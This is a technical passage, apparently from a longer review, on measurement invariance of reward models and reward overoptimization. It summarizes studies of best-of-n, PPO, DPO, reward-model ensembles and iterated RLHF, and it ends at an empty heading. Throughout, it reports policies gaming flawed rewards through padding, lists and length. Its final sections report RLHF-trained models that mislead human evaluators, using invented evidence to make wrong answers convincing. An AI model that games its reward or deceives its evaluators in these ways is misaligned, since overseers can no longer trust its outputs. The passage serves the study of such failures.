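Once an analyst knows which indicators are biased, they can let those indicators' parameters differ between groups and keep the rest equal. This is called partial invariance, and a common rule requires at least two indicators whose loadings and intercepts are equal across groups. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Simulations by Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt suggest that partial invariance can recover the groups' latent means fairly well even when most items are biased. But the analyst must free the right parameters, and often chooses them using the modification index, which Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, describes as the expected fall in chi-square from freeing one parameter.

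### From a biased grader to wrong decisions

A statistically significant bias may have little effect on which responses a developer accepts. In 2004 Roger Millsap and Oi-man Kwok proposed a way to calculate this effect, and *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (Lai, Kwok and colleagues, 2017) provided software for it. The analyst uses the fitted loadings, intercepts and variances to calculate the joint distribution of the latent variable and the total score in each group. A cut-off on each variable then divides the distribution into right and wrong decisions.

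Suppose responses with a quality above 1 are good enough, and a developer keeps every response whose average mark from the four graders is above 58, the mark expected at a quality of 1. The trained policy's responses average 0.5 higher in quality than the reference policy's, with the same spread. In the last column, one grader also gives the trained policy's responses 12 marks too many.

| | Reference policy | Trained policy, no bias | Trained policy, one biased grader |
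|---|---|---|---|
| Responses accepted | 17% | 32% | 45% |
| Accepted responses that are good (success ratio) | 75% | 82% | 66% |
| Good responses accepted (sensitivity) | 82% | 85% | 97% |
| Poor responses rejected (specificity) | 95% | 92% | 78% |

The last two columns show that the bias lowers the share of good responses among those accepted from 82% to 66%. If two graders had opposite biases of the same size, the average mark would not change, and neither would any decision. Lai and colleagues looked at 79 articles that tested invariance on real data and cited Millsap and Kwok, and found only one that calculated how bias affected selection.

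### Error rates under perfect invariance

The first two columns of the table differ even though the graders treat the two policies identically. The share of poor responses that get accepted rises from 5% to 8%. Most mistakes happen near the cut-off, and more of the trained policy's poor responses lie just below it.

Borsboom and colleagues proved that whenever a test is measurement invariant and two normally distributed groups have different means and the same spread, the group with the higher mean has a higher success ratio. That group also has higher sensitivity but lower specificity, and a smaller share of its rejected cases deserve rejection.

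Their result for groups with different spreads contained an error, which Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*. The corrected rule compares how far each group's mean lies above the quality threshold, in units of that group's own standard deviation. If the group with the narrower spread has the greater distance, it has the lower specificity, whereas the original paper stated the reverse. Heesen and Romeijn also showed that the results don't require normal distributions. They hold if the groups share a log-concave shape, a class that includes the uniform and exponential distributions, and better cases always have a higher chance of acceptance. A policy whose responses have become better and more uniform can easily meet the corrected rule's condition, so a developer should expect lower specificity even from a reward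 model that works exactly as before.

The accuracy that developers usually measure is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward. For normally distributed quality and error, it equals

1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π

With the earlier variances of 0.6 for quality and 0.4 for error, accuracy is 78%. If training makes the responses more alike, reducing the variance of quality to 0.1 while the error variance stays the same, accuracy falls to 65%. Accuracy can therefore fall on optimized responses even if the reward model hasn't changed. It can also stay steady when the reward model has changed, because a reward model that overrates every trained response by the same amount still ranks pairs of trained responses as well as before.

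### A design for best-of-n and for training

To apply these methods, a developer could use values of n, or checkpoints saved during training, as the groups, with the reference policy as the baseline. The cases are responses, for example eight from each group to each of 500 prompts. The indicators are rubric lines or several reward models, which the developer freezes before the comparison starts. Groups for different values of n should come from separate draws, because otherwise the same response may win at both n = 16 and n = 64.

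The reward used for selection should not be among the indicators. If it is, its intercept will shift for the same reason the algebra marks did. Selecting on the average of all the indicators is worse, because the selected group may then satisfy every equation even though its factor mean is inflated, as happened with the students admitted by exam total.

Prompts need their own level in the statistical model because comparisons don't fix a reward's zero point for each prompt. Pooling prompts would therefore mix shifts in quality with arbitrary shifts in the zero point. *Measure of Emotional Episodes with Music (MEEM)* reports a similar problem across vignettes, the short scenarios that respondents rate. Three of its five constructs passed the metric step, but none passed the scalar step, as the researchers had expected. A multilevel model can estimate a separate baseline for each prompt and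 indicator, and compare policies within prompts. The baselines must be the same for all policies, because subtracting each policy's own average would also subtract the change that the developer wants to study.

Responses to the same prompt also resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent responses would. If responses within a prompt correlate at 0.3, then 4,000 responses, eight to each prompt, estimate an average about as precisely as 1,300 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the chi-square test even more likely to reject invariance over trivial differences.

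A control group helps identify why invariance fails. *An Analysis of Response Shifts in Teacher Reports* tests invariance over time in schools with and without a school program to see whether the program changed how teachers rate behavior. As a control, a developer could train a second policy from the same starting point on answers that software can check. If the graders' intercepts shift only for the policy trained on the reward model, the shift probably comes from optimizing that reward rather than from training in general.

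Even then, the developer would not know which feature of the responses caused the shift. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) raises the same objection to multi-group factor analysis as a whole. A simple next step would be to add response length to the MIMIC equation. If β then drops to zero, padding probably explains the graders' generosity.

### Why a single reward can't be tested alone

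Suppose a developer has only one reward model, and average reward rises by 1.77 after optimization. Quality may have risen by 1.77, or quality may have risen by 1.06 and the intercept by 0.71, or the intercept may have risen by 1.77 with no change in quality. Constraining the intercept, loading and unique variance to be equal before and after optimization doesn't show which explanation is right. The factor model can normally still match the new mean and variance of the reward by changing the mean and variance of quality, so the data can't test whether the constraints hold.

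The configural step needs at least four indicators to test anything, because a one-factor model can exactly reproduce almost any set of positive correlations among three.

A developer with a single score therefore needs an outside criterion, such as human grades for a sample of responses from each group. Noise in the grades can make an invariant reward model look biased. Suppose the trained policy's responses are better by 1 point on average and the human grades have a reliability of 0.6. By Kelley's formula, trained responses are truly 0.4 points better, on average, than reference responses with the same human grade. An invariant reward model will score them 0.4 points higher, so it will appear to favor the trained policy. If two people grade each response independently, the developer can estimate the noise and correct for it.

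### A bias that every indicator shares

Adding indicators doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Let b be the amount of some irrelevant feature in a response, and suppose that each indicator j responds to it in proportion to its loading on quality:

x_j = α_j + λ_j·z + c·λ_j·b + u_j = α_j + λ_j·(z + c·b) + u_j

where c is the same for every indicator. The second form is an ordinary one-factor model whose factor is z + c·b. If optimization raises b, each indicator's mean rises by an amount proportional to its loading, exactly as it would if quality had risen. The intercepts, loadings and unique variances all stay equal, so every step passes, including the strict one. The estimated rise in "quality" is the rise in z plus c times the rise in b.

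For example, four reward models could each follow the earlier equation, 0.6·H + 0.6·L + e, with independent errors. If a policy learns only to pad, raising excess length L by 3.3 and leaving helpfulness H unchanged, all four rewards rise by 2. Factor analysis then shows perfect invariance and an improvement of 2.4 standard deviations, all of it due to length.

If the fourth reward model instead gives length a weight of only 0.2, its loading on the common factor is lower. The factor model therefore predicts that its reward will rise by 1.33, but it rises by only 0.67, so the scalar step fails. This failure is useful, but an analyst who assumes that most indicators are sound will free the fourth model's intercept because it differs from the other three, and keep those three more heavily biased models as anchors.

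The test for equal loadings can also miss a difference when all the loadings change by the same proportion. Klößner and Klopp simulated two groups of 500 people measured on six indicators, with every loading in the second group set to 4/7 of its value in the first. The test rejected equal loadings in 57 of 1,000 simulations, about as often as it would if they had been equal. A reward modeller who saw this result would conclude that the responses had become more alike in quality, when in fact all the indicators had become less sensitive to quality.

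Uneven biases are much easier to find. In two of the five experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024), randomly chosen participants watched videos that explained the rules behind figural matrices, a common type of intelligence test item. Their matrix scores became too high for their intelligence, and invariance failed severely. The videos didn't help with the rest of the intelligence test, so the other tasks could serve as a comparison.

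Developers can try to create such a contrast on purpose. For example, Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model that favored padding and newer ones that penalized it. If a developer used both kinds as indicators, a rise in padding would push their intercepts apart. This works only for biases the developer already suspects. If every available reward model overrates confident mistakes, the factor mean will include confidence, and comparing those models with each other will not remove it.

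### Welzel's objection

Some social scientists doubt that invariance tests should decide whether a measure is valid. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, the political scientists Welzel and Inglehart (2015) proposed judging a measure mainly by how it relates to other variables, which they call external linkage. Their example is an index of "emancipative values". Its items aren't closely correlated among individuals, but the index is strongly related to other variables across societies.

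In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that when a scale has a top and a bottom and groups have very different averages, invariance can fail for purely arithmetic reasons, even if people in every group understand the items in the same way. Pass-or-fail rubric lines are vulnerable to this. If 60% of reference responses pass a line, the variance of its score is 0.24. If 98% of trained responses pass it, the variance is 0.02, and the score can hardly covary with anything. An ordinary factor analysis would then give the line a lower loading, and the metric step might fail, even though the grader applies the line exactly as before.

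Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories can already handle such scales. The item-response model above does the same for pass-or-fail lines, though a line that nearly every response passes still provides little information. They also disputed the claim that a values index is formative, meaning that its items define the construct rather than reflect a common cause. This distinction matters for rubrics because accuracy, tone and formatting may be separate parts of what a developer means by quality. If so, they need not correlate, and a one-factor model is unsuitable. A one-factor model is better suited to several reward models trained to predict the same preferences.

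Their third reply is that external linkage assumes the scores are comparable. Fischer and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, likewise argue that relationships can match a theory's predictions and still contain bias. The earlier example of the ideal KL-penalized policy supports this argument, because the rewards overstated the improvement while their correlation with quality stayed the same.

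But Welzel is right that agreement among indicators can't establish what they measure. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered a questionnaire about intelligence with the word "intelligence" replaced by the meaningless word "gavagai". Their answers still had a clear factor structure and high internal consistency. Graders could likewise agree with one another while rewarding padding. To check for this, a developer needs to compare the average gain in reward with the average gain on an outside criterion, not just correlate the two. The criterion must also be free of the suspected bias, because annotators who also overrate padded answers will confirm the graders' mistake.

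## Experiments with a known gold reward

Checking a reward model against human grades is expensive. Experimenters can avoid the expense by treating the score of a separate, large reward model as the truth. Every response then has a known gold reward, including the strange ones that appear only after heavy optimization.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced this design to study overoptimization systematically. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as better. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy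 of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward measured in standard deviations from the initial policy's average, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

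Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The researchers found both formulas by trial rather than deriving them. The second has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

The normal model from the earlier sections predicts values for these coefficients. For best-of-n with normally distributed rewards, the mean proxy reward is about 1.33·d. At a reliability of 0.6, the two rewards correlate at √0.6, or 0.77, so gold reward in its own standard deviations should be about 1.03·d. This makes α about 1.03 and β 0. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and they expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β.

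A positive β contradicts the normal model. For best-of-n, gold reward then peaks at d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.16, the peak is one standard deviation above the start, at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400. But the fit doesn't show why β is positive. Heavy-tailed error can also bend the curve downwards, and if the relation between proxy and gold reward is already curved among ordinary responses, α and β don't cleanly separate the two kinds of Goodhart.

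Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from a smaller β. Changing the policy's size made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that the location of the peak depends more on the reward model than on the parent population, but the evidence is weak because the experiments included only two policy sizes.

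"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested KL penalties. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, a penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so its effect on gold reward was like stopping training early. The paper notes that this result may depend on its training settings.

### From 1,000 samples to 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then fitted its coefficients to those data, extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and found that the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. This is the clearest successful forecast of overoptimization in the reward model literature.

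The forecast extrapolated less far than the sample sizes suggest, since going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. It could still easily have been wrong, as a forecast from 1,000 samples would usually have failed badly in the earlier example with rare nonsense responses. The real decline must have been more gradual than in that example, at least on average over prompts. It may not be gradual on a single prompt. In one of the researchers' examples, the winner's gold reward rises, falls and then rises again as n grows.

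The experiment supports the idea that a developer can forecast the effect of harder selection from responses the reference policy has already produced. It gives less support to using psychometric theory for that forecast, because the successful formula came from looking at curves and the simplest psychometric model has no downturn.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward itself. Under best-of-n, the proxy reward plotted against d bent slightly below a straight line, whereas a normally distributed reward would bend very slightly above one. The upper tail of the proxy rewards was therefore probably lighter than a normal distribution's, which fits Kwa and colleagues' evidence for light tails. Repeated responses could also cause the downward bend, since n draws would then contain fewer than n distinct responses.

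### Gold reward against proxy reward

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The two curves were much more alike than when plotted against KL, but they still differed. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

The two curves can differ even though, by the earlier argument, pure selection doesn't change m(x), the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward x. Each point on the plot averages many responses, and the two methods spread the proxy rewards of those responses differently. In the normal example, best-of-16 winners have a proxy reward variance of 0.30, while the ideal KL-penalized policy with the same mean proxy reward keeps the original variance of 1.

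Suppose m(x) = 0.6x − 0.1x², which bends downwards. At a mean proxy reward of 1.77, gold reward has risen by 0.82 for best-of-n and by 0.75 for the ideal policy. The ideal policy gains less because its proxy rewards are more spread out, and m lies below its tangent at the mean on both sides. Best-of-n has the larger gain at every mean proxy reward, for any m that bends downwards throughout and any normally distributed proxy reward.

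Pure selection could therefore produce the larger initial gap under reinforcement learning, but not the higher peak if m bends downwards throughout, because best-of-n should then stay ahead. In that case, training must have changed the gold reward that goes with a given proxy reward, apparently for the better. This is surprising, because the argument about optimizers that search for errors suggests a change for the worse.

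The plot can't show whether m changed, however, because it averages over prompts. Best-of-n draws the same number of responses to every prompt, whereas KL-penalized training gains most on prompts where rewards vary widely. The two methods could therefore produce different averages even if m stayed fixed on every prompt. A proper test would compare responses that share both a prompt and a proxy reward.

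There is more direct evidence that training departs from ideal reweighting. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived what the ideal KL-penalized policy gains. If λ is the price of drifting, the gain in any reward r′ from optimizing a reward r is

Cov(r′, exp(r/λ) / average of exp(r/λ))

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's responses. With r as the proxy and r′ as the gold reward, this is a forecast of gold reward that requires no training. It is the counterpart of the ranking formula for best-of-n, and it has the same weakness, because rare responses with large weights may be missing from the sample.

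Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with the ideal policy, which gets the highest reward possible at each KL, on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the ideal. PPO and two other training methods fell well short, so much of their KL came from changes that didn't raise the reward. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning used so much more KL than best-of-n. A forecast for the ideal policy may therefore not hold for a trained one.

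### How much pressure the data can support

More preference data should allow harder optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no clean formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a formula from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

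σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms in the minimum come from separate limits. A policy within K nats of the reference can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above average.

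The researchers also show that a developer can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and ranks the responses completely. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the gain from choosing the best response is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of only about √2.

In practice, K should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons support ten times as many samples, which adds about 2.3 nats to K. The possible gain grows slowly. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

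To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy trained on labels without noise, a line in √M explained 80% of the variation and a line in M explained 57%.

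These fits are good evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence that it follows √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √(log M), and the line fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when labels had no noise. The rule about K concerns the location of the peak, but these fits describe only its height.

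The model's success is rather surprising, given its assumptions. If rewards are independent, a comparison between two responses carries no information about a third, yet developers train reward models to generalize to new responses. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed either. They had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that the researchers examined.

The result is evidence against treating reliability, in the measurement-theory sense, as a fixed property of a reward model. If reliability were fixed and errors were normal, gold reward would keep rising with n. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the comparisons distinguish good responses from average ones but provide no information about the very best that could guide further selection. The experiment can't show what happens under training, because best-of-n and exponential reweighting, the two methods it used, were both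 applied to the same fixed pool of responses.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the fact that any policy π is the ideal KL-penalized policy for the reward

r(x, y) = λ·log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

up to a shift for each prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards fit the annotators' choices.

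Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones, and the policies' win rate was used in place of gold reward. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When the KL penalty was weak, policies often did best after training on a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so these data can't show which is right.

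The experiment also cannot test prediction invariance. The policy is by definition an exact reweighting of the reference policy by its own implicit reward, so prediction invariance for that reward holds automatically at every checkpoint. Training changes the reward itself. The study does rule out the idea that overoptimization requires an optimizer to query a separate reward model on unfamiliar responses, because these policies got worse without generating any responses during training.

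Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preference data that don't fully determine the rewards. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B, so it is smallest whenever these are equal. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B achieves this, but so does one that nearly always answers C, because the data don't constrain C's reward.

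When the researchers added a length penalty to correct a known bias, policies still got worse at high KL, possibly more than they did without the penalty.

### Ensembles whose members share errors

A developer can also train several reward models and select on their average. In theory, how much this helps depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate. In the running example, each reward has a quality variance of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.4. If five models' errors have a pairwise correlation of c, their average has an error variance of 0.4·(1 + 4c)/5.

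| Reward used to select the best of 16 | Average quality of winners | Amount by which the reward overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Average of five, independent errors | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| Average of five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| Average of unlimited models, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

When the reward models' errors are correlated, an ensemble of five achieves most of the possible benefit, and adding more models can't remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for KL-penalized training. As the ensemble grows, a policy that optimizes it approaches the performance of one that optimizes the gold reward if the models' errors average out, but not if the models share errors.

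Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, obtained encouraging results in a setting close to Gao and colleagues'. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller proxies differing only in random seed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They tried scoring each response by the average of the five rewards, by the lowest, and by the average minus a penalty for the variance among them.

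Both of these cautious rewards eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n, up to n = 12,500. The plain average still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rewards also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the policy's final performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

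This setup allowed a test of the earlier prediction that a second reward model overstates the winners' quality in proportion to the error it shares with the selecting model. As predicted, the winners scored highest with the model that selected them, lower with models that had the same pretraining, and lowest with models that had different pretraining. The experiment can't show how large the shared error is, because the winners' true quality is unknown.

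Ensembles with varied pretraining also produced better responses. On summarization with the largest reward models, responses chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's responses 85% of the time, compared with 87% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with varied pretraining.

Reinforcement learning still led to the exploitation of errors that every ensemble member shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred answers. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, except when the reward was for factual accuracy, in which case they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A penalty for disagreement can't prevent this, because the reward models agree on these errors.

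The two studies differ partly because their labels came from different sources. Coste and colleagues took labels from their gold model and added random errors, which averaging and caution can reduce. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, so any habit of the annotators affects all the reward models alike. If a gold model has such a habit, the experiment counts it as part of quality.

### Retraining the reward model

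Developers often stop before gold reward falls, collect comparisons on the new policy's responses, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this practice. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, as they do if KL grows with the square of the number of training steps. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is k times the gain from one round:

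R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k. It helps only with the β term, so on the researchers' interpretation it does not reduce regressional Goodhart. This agrees with test theory, in which a new test of the same reliability has just as much error for selection to pick up.

The formula rests on strong assumptions, as its predictions for multiple rounds show. With one round, gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β·d. With k rounds, the peak is k times as high and occurs at k times that value of d. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, one round can gain at most 0.74, at a KL of 55 nats, while four rounds could gain 2.96. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large enough k.

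In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero at KL values above about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in all versions.

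The best version combined the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each time. Part of its advantage came from having more data. Another version kept the amount of data constant by training each reward model only on the newest comparisons, and it also did much better than the first round. This supports the prediction that a reward model's accuracy depends on which policy supplied its training data.

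Wolf and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of the formula with log k. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round stopped, after a short step. When the researchers let policies continue from the previous round, each round was long enough to overoptimize, and the policies didn't recover. Average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new reward models. A better test needs a new policy that is still good enough to improve.

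### The gold model is a learned evaluator too

In all these experiments, the gold reward is itself the output of a trained model. If the gold model rewards padding and the proxy learns to do the same, a policy that only pads its answers will raise both rewards, and the experimenter will find no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

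An example from the paper illustrates the problem. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the winning response is the correct answer, a sponge, and its gold reward is 0.48. With n = 30,000, the winner is a confused sentence about potholes, and its gold reward is 0.55. The gold reward increases on this prompt even though a human reader would consider the second response a failure.

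Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of the same problem on a larger scale. They evaluated trained policies with a large reward model that had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, and with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those data. They found more overoptimization when PaLM 2 was the judge. A gold model that supplies the proxy's labels is at least as closely related to the proxy as the large reward model was to the smaller ones, so experiments with gold models probably understate how much quality is lost.

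Conclusions about which method is better can also depend on the choice of gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with two kinds of AI judge, one that reasons before its verdict and one that answers at once. Their gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories, rated the policies trained with the quick judge higher in seven of eight comparisons. In one of those seven, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line, a repetition that a model judging two stories at a time cannot detect. When a different language model judged 80 pairs of stories from two of the eight comparisons, the quick judge's policies won 42, close to the 40 expected by chance.

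## Reward accuracy tracked while the policy changes

Some researchers have compared evaluators with human verdicts, answer keys or test suites instead of a gold model, using responses from a policy partway through training.

### Two reward models from one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) used a second reward model to check the one used in training. They collected people's choices between pairs of responses, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters, split the comparisons in half, and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the policies' responses with both. The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were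 more robust.

If selection alone raised the scores and the errors were normally distributed, the second model's gain would be a fixed fraction of the first model's gain from the start. If the two models agree closely at first and then diverge, it looks more like the policy has begun to exploit errors specific to one model, although a small proportional gap would also be hard to see early in training.

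The check can't detect errors that both reward models share, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, their annotators often preferred responses with broken web links, and both halves of the data would contain that preference.

They also noticed that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, and suggested that training might then behave much like drawing many responses and keeping the best. But their own derivation gives a more general explanation. For a small change in the policy, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while KL grows with the square of that size. Almost any small change that affects reward would therefore produce this square-root relationship, whether it reweighted existing responses by reward or altered them in some other way.

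For the human check, annotators talked with snapshots of the policy and chose between their responses. The policy improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy was trained to write one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas the annotators held whole conversations with the snapshots. When Bai and colleagues scored the annotators' conversations with the reward model, its prediction came much closer to the annotators' choices. The rest of the gap may be because the reward model overrated the trained policy's responses.

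### A changed mix or a changed measure

The same study found that the final reward model picked the response people preferred in 74% of pairs from the initial models, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. This decline could have happened without any damage to the reward model, because better responses are harder to tell apart. If quality and error are normally distributed, shrinking the standard deviation of quality by roughly a third would lower accuracy from 74% to 67% with no change in the errors. Bai and colleagues found a similar decline when they kept only pairs where both responses scored above a threshold, and they name the narrower spread in quality as one of the causes.

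With right and wrong answers the distinction is easier to see. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones.

| | Before training | More wrong responses, same judge | Same mix, judge misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that are correct | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Correct responses approved | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong responses approved | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Approved responses that are correct | 82% | 66% | 69% |

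The last row falls by a similar amount in both cases. We can tell whether the judge has changed only from its approval rates for correct responses and for wrong responses, which must each stay the same for measurement invariance to hold.

### Approval of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured one of these approval rates directly, with people as the judges. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a policy against a reward that stands in for human judgement. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote programs. The researchers checked the answers against an answer key and the programs against a full set of software tests.

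The researchers trained the question-answering policy separately against two reward models. One was built from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses. For programs they used a simpler reward, given for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, were paid more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether a response came from before or after training.

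After training, the share of responses that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have been for incorrect programs.

To compare approval of wrong answers, Wen and colleagues used only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

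| Task and training reward | Wrong responses approved before | Wrong responses approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from evaluations of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People judge wrong responses differently depending on whether the policy produced them before or after training, which directly violates measurement invariance.

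Some wrong responses are less wrong than others, so an error rate can shift even if invariance holds, when more of the poor responses lie close to the threshold. This could matter for programs, since a program can fail one test or all of them. It matters little for the questions, because each had only two answers. If the policy was wrong both before and after training, it chose the same wrong answer each time, and only its argument changed. Before training, the arguments were sometimes irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing.

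The evaluators remained careful. They used the full three minutes for answers from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. Depending on the task and reward, 71% to 90% of them made more errors on responses from after training. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the shift.

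None of the policies had trained on these evaluators' verdicts, so the evaluators acted as a second reward model, but they shared the first one's errors. On programs, the training reward correlated at 0.59 with a person's verdict, almost as highly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The experiment doesn't show what experts without a time limit would have approved, and current policies are far stronger than the ones tested. But a developer who had relied on such evaluators for the gold labels would have recorded an improvement when there was almost none.

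### A judge that stayed calibrated

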